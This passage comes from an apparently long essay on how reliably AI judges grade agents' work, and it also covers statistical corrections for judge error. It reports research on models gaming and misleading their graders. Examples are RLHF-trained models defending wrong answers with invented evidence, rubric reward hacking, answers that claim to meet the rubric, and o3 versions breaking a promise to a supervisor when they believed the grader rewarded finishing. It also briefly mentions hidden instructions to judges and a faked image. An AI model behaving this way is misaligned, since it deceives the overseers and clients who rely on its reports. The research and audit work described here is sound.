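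Developers can deal with the effect of answer order fairly easily by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the answers, or by choosing the order at random. Random order stops a preference for the first answer from favouring any model, but it also makes some verdicts random, which makes the gap between two models look smaller. If a judge picked the first answer regardless of quality in half of all comparisons, a deliverable that deserved to win 80% of the time would win only 65%.

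*BenGER* offers some evidence that the judge doesn't reward answers just for being long. Among 6,959 model answers to published exam cases, Nagl and colleagues found 992 that were long but shallow. These answers often ran to over 2,000 words, but the judge gave them no more than half marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts. In a smaller comparison, the version of Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning wrote twice as many words as the version with it and scored 3.5 points lower.

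So length alone doesn't win high marks from this judge, which has a detailed rubric and a reference solution. But these figures don't rule out a small bonus for length, because the longer answers also differed in other ways. A better test would be to pad an answer without adding substance and see whether the mark changes. Length could also have more effect on a judge without a rubric.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that prefers its own company's work may be right. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's is one way to tell. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement when it judged other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect the larger gap on OpenAI's models with earlier findings that models favour their own answers.

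There is a similar hint in *BenGER*. GPT-5.4 mini marked its own solutions 2.5 points higher on average than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, while the other five judges marked DeepSeek's higher by 5.2 to 10.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini did not favour the larger GPT-5.4 in this way, so it may have overlooked the kind of mistake it makes itself rather than recognised its company's style. Each average comes from only 15 solutions.

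Nagl and colleagues think that any preference judges have for their own provider's models is limited, because the ranking of models barely changed between judges and because all the judges, whichever company made them, agreed less with people on model-written work. Both points are fair, but a ranking of 12 very unequal models can stay nearly the same even if a judge ranks itself a place or two too high.

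DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, also looked for self-preference, using five judges and two small models that coach dental hygiene students. They compared the gap each judge found between the two coaches with the gap a control judge found. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own model family. However, no dental hygiene expert graded the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the judges' shared view of the coaches was correct.

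### Mistakes that judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that model judges make related mistakes, so a panel of judges from several companies may correct fewer of them than it would if the mistakes were unrelated. On all seven datasets that used graded scores, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. This remained true when they had more time to reason, which changed their accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

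Errors in the labels could also explain this, so it doesn't prove that the judges made the same mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the labels are right on 80%, and all the errors are independent. The judges will agree with each other 82% of the time but with the labels only 74% of the time. To find out which explanation is correct, someone would have to recheck the cases where the judges give the same answer and the label differs.

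The point differences in *BenGER* are better evidence of a shared error because each comparison uses the average of three blind reviewers. Averaging the marks of all six judges would give scores about 2.7 points too high on human and co-written solutions and 8.1 points too high on model-written ones.

An error shared by a whole panel of judges is also harder to notice than one judge's inflated score for a new model, which will stand out from the other scores. If all the judges overlook the same hidden faults, their agreement will look like confirmation that the new model is excellent.

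### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Supporters of model judges can reply that most people use benchmarks to choose between models, which only requires a judge to rank them correctly. The judge that overrated GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and placed those two well above the earlier models. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring what models can do.

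In *BenGER*, as with the two judges in *SkillForgeBench*, the choice of judge mattered much less for ranking the models than for deciding how much of their work to accept. When the other five judges each marked the same work by 12 models, their rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4 mini's. But the share of solutions that a judge passed ranged from 58% for Opus 4.7 to 88% for Qwen.

High correlations are also easier to get when some of the models are much worse than others. All six judges agreed that Llama 4 was far behind Opus 4.7, a gap most people could see without a judge. They disagreed about the top models, which are the ones buyers are usually choosing between. Four judges put Opus 4.7 first and two chose GPT-5.4.

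A judge can also rank models correctly but misstate how fast they are improving. On the Remote Labor Index, people's acceptance rate rose from 3.3% for the earlier models to 8.33% for Opus 4.8, or about 2.5-fold, while the judge's acceptance rate rose about sixfold. Someone using the judge's figures to predict when agents will be able to take over freelance work would choose a date that is much too early.

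Mixing human and model verdicts can reverse the ranking of two models. People accepted 15.8% of Fable 5's work, and the model judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, so a leaderboard that combined the two figures would put GPT-5.5 ahead. Yet people accepted Fable 5's work about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5's.

### Newer judges and retrained judges

Another reply is that judges will improve along with the models they grade. If the main problem is that agents can't operate professional software, agents that learn to use it will become better at both the work and judging it. But they will also make fewer obvious mistakes in their work, so judges have to improve quickly enough to catch the mistakes that are harder to see.

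A newer model isn't always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive judges from two model families on collections of chatbot answers and found that no judge was best on every collection. In the Qwen3 family, going from the smallest model to the next size raised accuracy on one collection from 46.3% to 61.7%, but further increases in size brought smaller and less regular gains. Successive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

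Replacing the judge also makes old and new scores hard to compare. If a model scored 18% with last year's judge and its successor scores 15% with this year's, the successor may be worse or the new judge may be stricter. Running both judges on both models' work would show which explanation is right, but only people can tell whether either judge is accurate.

There is also evidence that judges can be accurate on newer models when their job is narrower. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 marked Opus 4.8's work against specific criteria and agreed with people on about 96% of decisions. The other judge accepted freelance projects by the same model more than twice as often as people did. The tasks and judges differed, but the contrast suggests that large errors aren't inevitable when a judge has clear criteria and can inspect the evidence.

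Developers can also update a judge regularly. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with small judges they had trained on examples of correct judging. For each question, which had a known solution, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%.

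They trained some judges on the weaker models' answers and others on the stronger models', then calculated two differences:

change on newer work = old judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on weak answers

gain from retraining = new judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on strong answers

Here the "old" judge was trained on weak models' answers and the "new" judge on strong models' answers. On the maths problems, the old judge did worse on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers for every combination of three judge models and three training methods. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, because a strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing. The gain from retraining is a fairer measure of what retraining can fix, since it compares both judges on the same answers. That gain was positive in every case and reached 7.6 percentage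 points for the largest judge.

The new judges did nearly as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better, so an updated judge can still be useful for older work. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers also gave much of the benefit of training a new one. But nearly all the judges did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, so an updated judge may still struggle with a new kind of task.

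Singh and colleagues could retrain with little effort because a program could check which answers were right. For a building plan or a market report, people have to supply the correct verdicts, and do so again when the work changes. Regular recalibration therefore reduces the need for human reviewers but doesn't remove it.

A judge's error rates also need to be measured on new models before anyone relies on those models' scores. Statistical methods such as the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* can allow for these error rates, but rates measured on last year's models may be far too low. The false-pass rate for GPT-5.5's work was at least 12%, so someone who assumed 3% would have removed only a small part of the inflation in its score.

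### The 41.3% score and what would settle the question

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, more than two and a half times the score human reviewers gave Fable 5. It is unclear who graded Fable 5.2's work. The Center for AI Safety says that its partner Scale Labs runs the benchmark's human evaluations and that developers can contact Scale Labs to have a model evaluated.

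If Scale Labs' reviewers graded Fable 5.2, the two scores are comparable and the improvement is very large. If a model judge did, the true rate could be much lower. If that judge inflated the rate 2.9 times, as with GPT-5.5, a score of 41.3% would mean a true rate of about 14%. If it accepted all the good work and 12% of the bad, the true rate would be about 33%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used such a judge, but because the true rate could vary this much, published scores should come with the name of the grader.

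The newest models look less impressive in a separate test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. This doesn't contradict the 41.3%, because a model can complete many freelance projects and still fall short of what one employer wants.

The best way to find out whether a judge has stayed accurate would be to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers again whenever a new generation of models comes out. The reviewers would mark a random sample of the new models' work without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model produced each piece. They should also mark some older work that people have already reviewed. If they are stricter about that work than before, human standards have changed, and new disagreements with the judge may not mean that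 it has become less accurate.

Such an audit doesn't have to be large. If people accept about 8% of the work, a sample of 109 deliverables will contain about 100 that they reject. A judge with a false-pass rate of 3% would wrongly accept about three of these, and one with a rate of 12% about twelve. With three reviewers per deliverable and the benchmark's original average of 11.4 minutes per review, the audit would take about 62 hours of reviewing.

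If the judge's error rates stayed about the same over several model generations, that would be strong evidence for supervising it less. If false passes kept rising, developers would need to recalibrate before publishing each new set of scores. Since better work takes longer to check, at least part of the sample should go to experts with enough time to open the source files, check the calculations and use the deliverable as the client would.

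## Can work win approval without being better?

Developers use reviewers' verdicts to choose between several attempts at a task and to train new models. Both uses favour work that the reviewer rates highly, including work that the reviewer overrates. If a reviewer overrates long reports, a long report is more likely to be chosen, and a model trained on that reviewer's scores will learn to write longer reports.

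### How picking the best attempt inflates its score

Suppose an agent writes four versions of the van maker's market report, and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score combines the report's true quality with the judge's error:

score = quality + error

Suppose a report's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. The standard deviation of scores is then √2 times that of quality. The best of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of four reports scores on average 1.03 × √2, or 1.46, standard deviations of quality above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to that lead, so the winning report is on average only 0.73 standard deviations better than the mean, and half of its apparent gain is error.

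Choosing this way still achieves 71% of the 1.03 gain a perfect judge would have produced. More attempts increase both the real gain and the error.

| Attempts | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The share of the gain that is real equals the intraclass correlation, which is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

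If the judge's errors vary twice as much as quality, the highest-scoring of four attempts scores 2.30 standard deviations of quality above average but is only 0.46 better. Errors can come to outweigh differences in quality even if the judge gets no worse, because a capable agent's attempts may all be about equally good. The errors may also depend on quality. If a judge rewards confident claims, and the most confident reports are the least careful, picking the highest score can give a worse result than picking at random.

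*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much is gained by letting a model choose among chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions, and its choices were compared with reference scores supplied with the data. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

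Much of the 0.47 correlation came from GPT-5 recognising that some questions had better answers than others. That doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking it directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. That test was easier because it included some deliberately bad answers, and Landesberg found that the benefit didn't always carry over to choosing among four.

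Selecting the highest-scoring attempt can exploit a reviewer's mistake only if an attempt happens to trigger it, but training can make such attempts more common. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an invented statistic raises the score once, the model may learn to invent statistics regularly.

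### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether such training misleads people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model usually learns from an automatic score that imitates people's ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

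Reviewers approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task and what the training rewarded | False passes before training | False passes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, score imitating ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, score imitating general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
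| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models often defended wrong answers with irrelevant quotations or contradicted themselves. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs became harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

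Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer never received the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scorer could reward only arguments that sounded plausible.

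Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model did barely better than guessing, so access to the full story mattered a great deal. Even with the shortened stories, though, accuracy no longer fell as the automatic score rose, which suggests that the older model had also contributed to the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers or the other two experiments, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

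The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training on human feedback, but better evidence about training against a reviewer who can't check the facts. Some reviewers of agents' work are in that position, such as a judge who has to assess citations without opening the sources.

### Polished work that leaves the job to the recipient

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about polished but unhelpful work comes from surveys on workslop. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues reported the first in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025). BetterUp says it was an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, conducted in August and September 2025.

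BetterUp reports that about 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the previous month, and that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of the work they received. According to Fortune, each case took nearly two hours to deal with, and workslop cost $186 a month based on respondents' own salaries. The follow-up article *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents admitted to sending some. Later surveys brought the total to nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK. Among the Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop, according to BetterUp.

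These figures show that many workers recognise the problem, but not that AI has made it more common. In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins points out that the survey doesn't compare AI work with what the same colleagues would have sent otherwise. People wrote bad memos before AI, and the AI versions may be better. The survey covered AI work that wasted time but not AI work that saved it. Respondents had to guess which work came from AI. BetterUp also sells training that it presents as a remedy.

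The survey may also miss the workslop that was most convincing, because respondents can only report what they noticed. Someone who accepted a market report and used a wrong figure from it may never find out.

### Training against rubrics

Developers increasingly train models by having a model judge decide how many written criteria each answer meets. This provides a score for questions that have no single correct answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a higher score from this training means better answers. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

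Researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three still stronger models, which took no part in the training, checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

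| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, so a better judge helps.

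The strong judge didn't solve the problem, however. After a model was trained on medical questions with that judge, the panel used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

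The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and only about 9% to checking for errors or unwanted content. A rubric for the van report can easily require competitors' prices, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant paragraph an agent might add. The model therefore scored higher by including more. During training, its answers grew much longer and contained more incorrect claims.

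Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models instead of human experts as the independent reviewers. Each model agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't show that experts would share the panel's overall preferences. The panel may have rated answers lower for being long, although that wouldn't explain the loss of factual correctness.

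*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised the score for covering relevant material by 5 points, while the score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half the original. Judges that didn't see the rubric (also models) preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and another in nearly all.

A trained model may learn to address the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric, and the judge could reward the claim. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers regraded these answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone. In one training run, all eight answers to a question received full marks 41% of the time, so the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones.

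Better rubrics can delay the point at which further training makes a model's work worse. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on the initial rubrics for health and finance questions peaked early and then quickly got worse on outside tests. Models kept improving for much longer when the rubrics had been refined by comparing several pairs of excellent and varied answers. Rubrics based on poor answers may only help a judge recognise obvious mistakes, which a well-trained model no longer makes.

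Scoring experts' work can also reveal a bad rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics that at first gave model writing 7.6 points and expert writing 3.4. These rubrics penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose and rewarded surface polish as if it were skill. After repeated revision against examples of expert writing, the model's score on separate examples fell to 2.7 and the experts' rose to 5.0. But the revision assumed that the experts' writing was better, so the new rubrics could partly reward signs that a person wrote the text, even though the instructions warned against this.

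### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can exploit a grader's mistakes out of habit, without knowing that a grader exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models also learn to work out what a grader rewards and act on it, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help the user and one that aims to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

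The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. Their method has three steps:

1. They train one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

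If only the grader's preference were in the documents, the model might assume that users shared it. Putting the two in conflict forces the model to choose:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

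The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the effect extended to honesty. In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

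| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest or very dishonest depending on what it predicts the grader will reward. Someone who tested it only with a grader known to reward honesty would see the 9% figure.

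The experiment has important limits. OpenAI's users never had access to these versions of o3, most of the tests involved programming, and the invented documents may have influenced the model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also apply their conclusions only to the kinds of task they tested. The results suggest that an agent's behaviour under review may be a poor guide to its behaviour on parts of the job it thinks nobody will check, but they don't show that reward-seeking models write worse reports.

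### When higher approval reflects better work

Some ways of pleasing a reviewer also help the client. In GDPval, GPT-5's files often had obvious faults, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a long prompt with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect the layout, check its work for correctness, and avoid unusual characters and excess words. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

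The 5-point rise in experts' preference for GPT-5's work therefore reflects a benefit to a client who would otherwise have to repair the slides or guess what was behind the black squares. The prompt also asked for correctness checks, so the whole gain can't be credited to presentation. Experts in the occupation made the comparisons with the request and reference files in front of them, so the gain can't be dismissed as polish either.

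Review can also improve work before the client sees it. For its newer tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had each agent revise its work after feedback from a critic, because agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5.

The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop improved the results, but gives no figures for the same models without it. The record scores don't show whether the loop helped, because the models, software and budgets had also changed. The loop also let through GPT-5.5's faked picture of the bathroom. Still, human reviewers who had no part in the loop decided which projects passed, so the published scores don't depend on the critic's approval.

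Training against rubrics can bring real gains as well. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with several judges, giving more weight to confident verdicts and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. This model did better on two outside tests than models trained with any single judge. One test, GPQA Diamond, has multiple-choice science questions with known answers, so a persuasive style can't raise the score. Simply averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge.

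In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge used for training measured an improvement of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a judge from another company measured 0.023. Perhaps only about 60% of the gain was real. But the test had only 81 questions, and the second judge marked newly written answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Telling real gains from apparent ones

The simplest check is to have a new reviewer score the winner. In the example with four reports, a second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would put the winner 0.73 standard deviations above average, which is its true lead. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would put it 1.09 standard deviations above average. A second review by a similar model can therefore repeat part of the first reviewer's overestimate.

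*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a judge from the same model family as the training judge found a smaller loss of quality than judges from other families did. Developers should therefore use a judge from a different family or, preferably, people with enough time and access to the source files. For their integrity check, Lee and colleagues had to compare 135 AI-written research papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 of the papers failed.

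The criteria, as well as the judge, need to differ from those used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was independent of the training judge, but it still preferred the worse answers when it used the training rubric. A fair test would include an overall comparison without a rubric and criteria not used in training. It would also use new tasks, in case the model has learned what a judge likes in answers to a particular set of questions.

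During training, a model's scores may keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test for this that runs every 20 training steps. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both mark the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's falls, further training is making the answers worse. The researchers also track the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet, which can show where the training judge is too lenient.

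Testers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. Nagl lists tricks that a grader of legal answers should resist, including padding, copying out the facts of the case, citing fake authorities and hiding instructions to the judge in the answer. Testers could add each trick to answers that experts have already marked and check whether the score rises even though the legal analysis is no better. Nagl concludes that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation.

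A reviewer stops being independent once developers select for its approval. If a company trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one its outside reviewer scores highest, that score will be inflated, just as the score of the best of four market reports was. The company then needs another reviewer or a fresh set of tasks to find out how good the agent is.

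## Which decisions can an imperfect review support?

A judge that makes mistakes can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a model judge passes 90% of good deliverables (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). A company could use this judge to choose between two agents, to estimate how much of an agent's work is acceptable, or to decide whether to rely on one particular report.

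### Choosing between two agents

The share of work that a judge passes includes both correct passes and false passes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 20% of agent A's work is good and 10% of agent B's is, this judge passes 22% of A's work and 13.5% of B's. Both rates are too high, but A is still ahead. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.5, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Given enough work to compare, even a mediocre judge will rank two agents correctly if its error rates are the same for both.

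The judge's error rates may not be the same for both agents. If B's mistakes are harder to spot and the judge fails only 80% of B's bad work, it passes 27% of B's work and puts B ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with two small models that answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference.

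A judge that is barely better than guessing on one model's answers is an extreme case, but raw verdicts can also mislead in milder ones. On maths questions, where the two models were almost level, Mistral Large's J values were closer together (0.40 and 0.52), yet its raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points. When two agents perform almost equally well, people therefore need to check some of each agent's work.

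### Estimating how much work is acceptable

An estimate needs more than the right order. If the judge's error rates are known, the equation above can be solved for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an observed rate of 12%, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%.

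If the specificity is really 0.90, the true rate is only 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. At 0.88, false passes alone would explain the 12%. Sensitivity matters much less because, when most work is bad, the judge has far more chances to pass bad work than to fail good work. Lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 only raises the estimate from 8.2% to 9.3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge's raw score is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this judge the point is one third, so its raw scores overrate weak agents and underrate strong ones.

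*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

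With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. The paper's margins of error account for this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that error rates vary across the 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes these rates are constant, which is risky for agents' work because a judge tuned on earlier models passed far too much of the work of newer ones.

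### Combining a few human reviews with many model verdicts

Another method starts from the judge's average and adjusts it by how much people disagreed with the judge on a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general version. For pass rates, it is:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unreviewed work + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the reviewed sample

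Suppose a judge passes 18% of 1,000 deliverables that nobody else has reviewed. People and the judge both review a random sample of 100 others. The judge passes 17 of these. People pass 7 of those 17 and fail everything else, so the judge made 10 false passes. Its pass rate on the sample is 10 points higher than people's. Subtracting those 10 points from 18% gives an estimate that people would pass 8% of the 1,000.

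The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, combines the uncertainty from both sets of work:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 100 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 1,000)

The variances are 0.090 and 0.148, which give a standard error of about 3.2 points. Using only the 100 human verdicts gives an estimate of 7% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the company would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge. The judge was wrong about 10 deliverables in the sample, while only 7 were good, so its errors vary more than the human verdicts do.

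Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repair this by giving the judge's contribution a weight, w:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on the unreviewed work − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A weight of 0 uses only the human verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts correlate, and can be calculated from the sample. Here it is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 7.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points. People would have to review about 150 deliverables to match that precision without the judge, so using it saves about 50 reviews. The saving may be somewhat smaller, because a sample with only seven good deliverables gives only a rough estimate of the best weight.

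The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such weight, so it can also do worse than human reviews alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, with accuracy q, and its verdicts are free and unlimited, the correction is more precise than the same number of human reviews only when:

true rate × (1 − true rate) > q × (1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

A judge with 90% accuracy meets this condition only if between 17% and 83% of the work is good. If 8% is good, the judge needs about 94% accuracy. The researchers tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another set of chatbot comparisons.

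The methods also fail under different conditions. Suppose a benchmark's organisers choose a sample in which half the work is good, to get plenty of good and bad work. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 47.5% of the sample, 2.5 points less than people do. If the organisers add those 2.5 points to the judge's 12% on the real work, they get 14.5%, but the true figure is 8.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 8.2%, because it takes only the two error rates from the sample.

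Prediction-powered inference needs a reviewed sample that resembles the rest of the work. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the sample must not be used to build the model whose predictions it corrects. A company that adjusts its judge's instructions to fit 100 reviewed deliverables therefore needs another 100 to measure the remaining errors. If the company reviews a new random sample from each new agent, the method doesn't depend on the judge's error rates on earlier agents.

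### Accepting a single deliverable

These corrections work on totals, so they can show that about 10 of every 100 deliverables are false passes, but not which ones. Someone with a single report needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that the judge passed it.

Suppose 8% of the work is good, and a judge is right about 90% of the good work and 90% of the bad. Of 1,000 deliverables, 80 are good and the judge passes 72 of them. It also passes 92 of the 920 bad ones. So 72 of the 164 deliverables it passes, or 44%, are good. The table shows how this share changes for the same judge when more of the work is good.

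| Share of all work that is good | Share of passes that are good | Share of rejections that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 44% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

When good work is rare, the judge's rejections are much more trustworthy than its passes. A company could discard the rejected work and have people check only the 164 passes. Checking them would take 31 hours at the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per review, compared with 190 hours for all 1,000 deliverables. At GDPval's 109 minutes, it would take 298 hours instead of 1,817. Discarding the rejected work would lose the company eight good deliverables.

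Whether 44% is enough depends on what a mistake costs. If a good market report saves the van maker $2,000 and a bad one costs $10,000, relying on an unchecked report pays off only if it has more than an 83% chance of being good. For a list of ideas that somebody will read critically anyway, a much lower chance would be enough.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge may be more reliable on some cases than on others. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let model judges decide only the cases on which they are likely to agree with people. The method has four steps:

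1. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human reviewers.
2. The judge sees examples of one person's preferences and gives its verdict on a new case, then repeats this with examples from other people. If the verdicts differ, its confidence is low.
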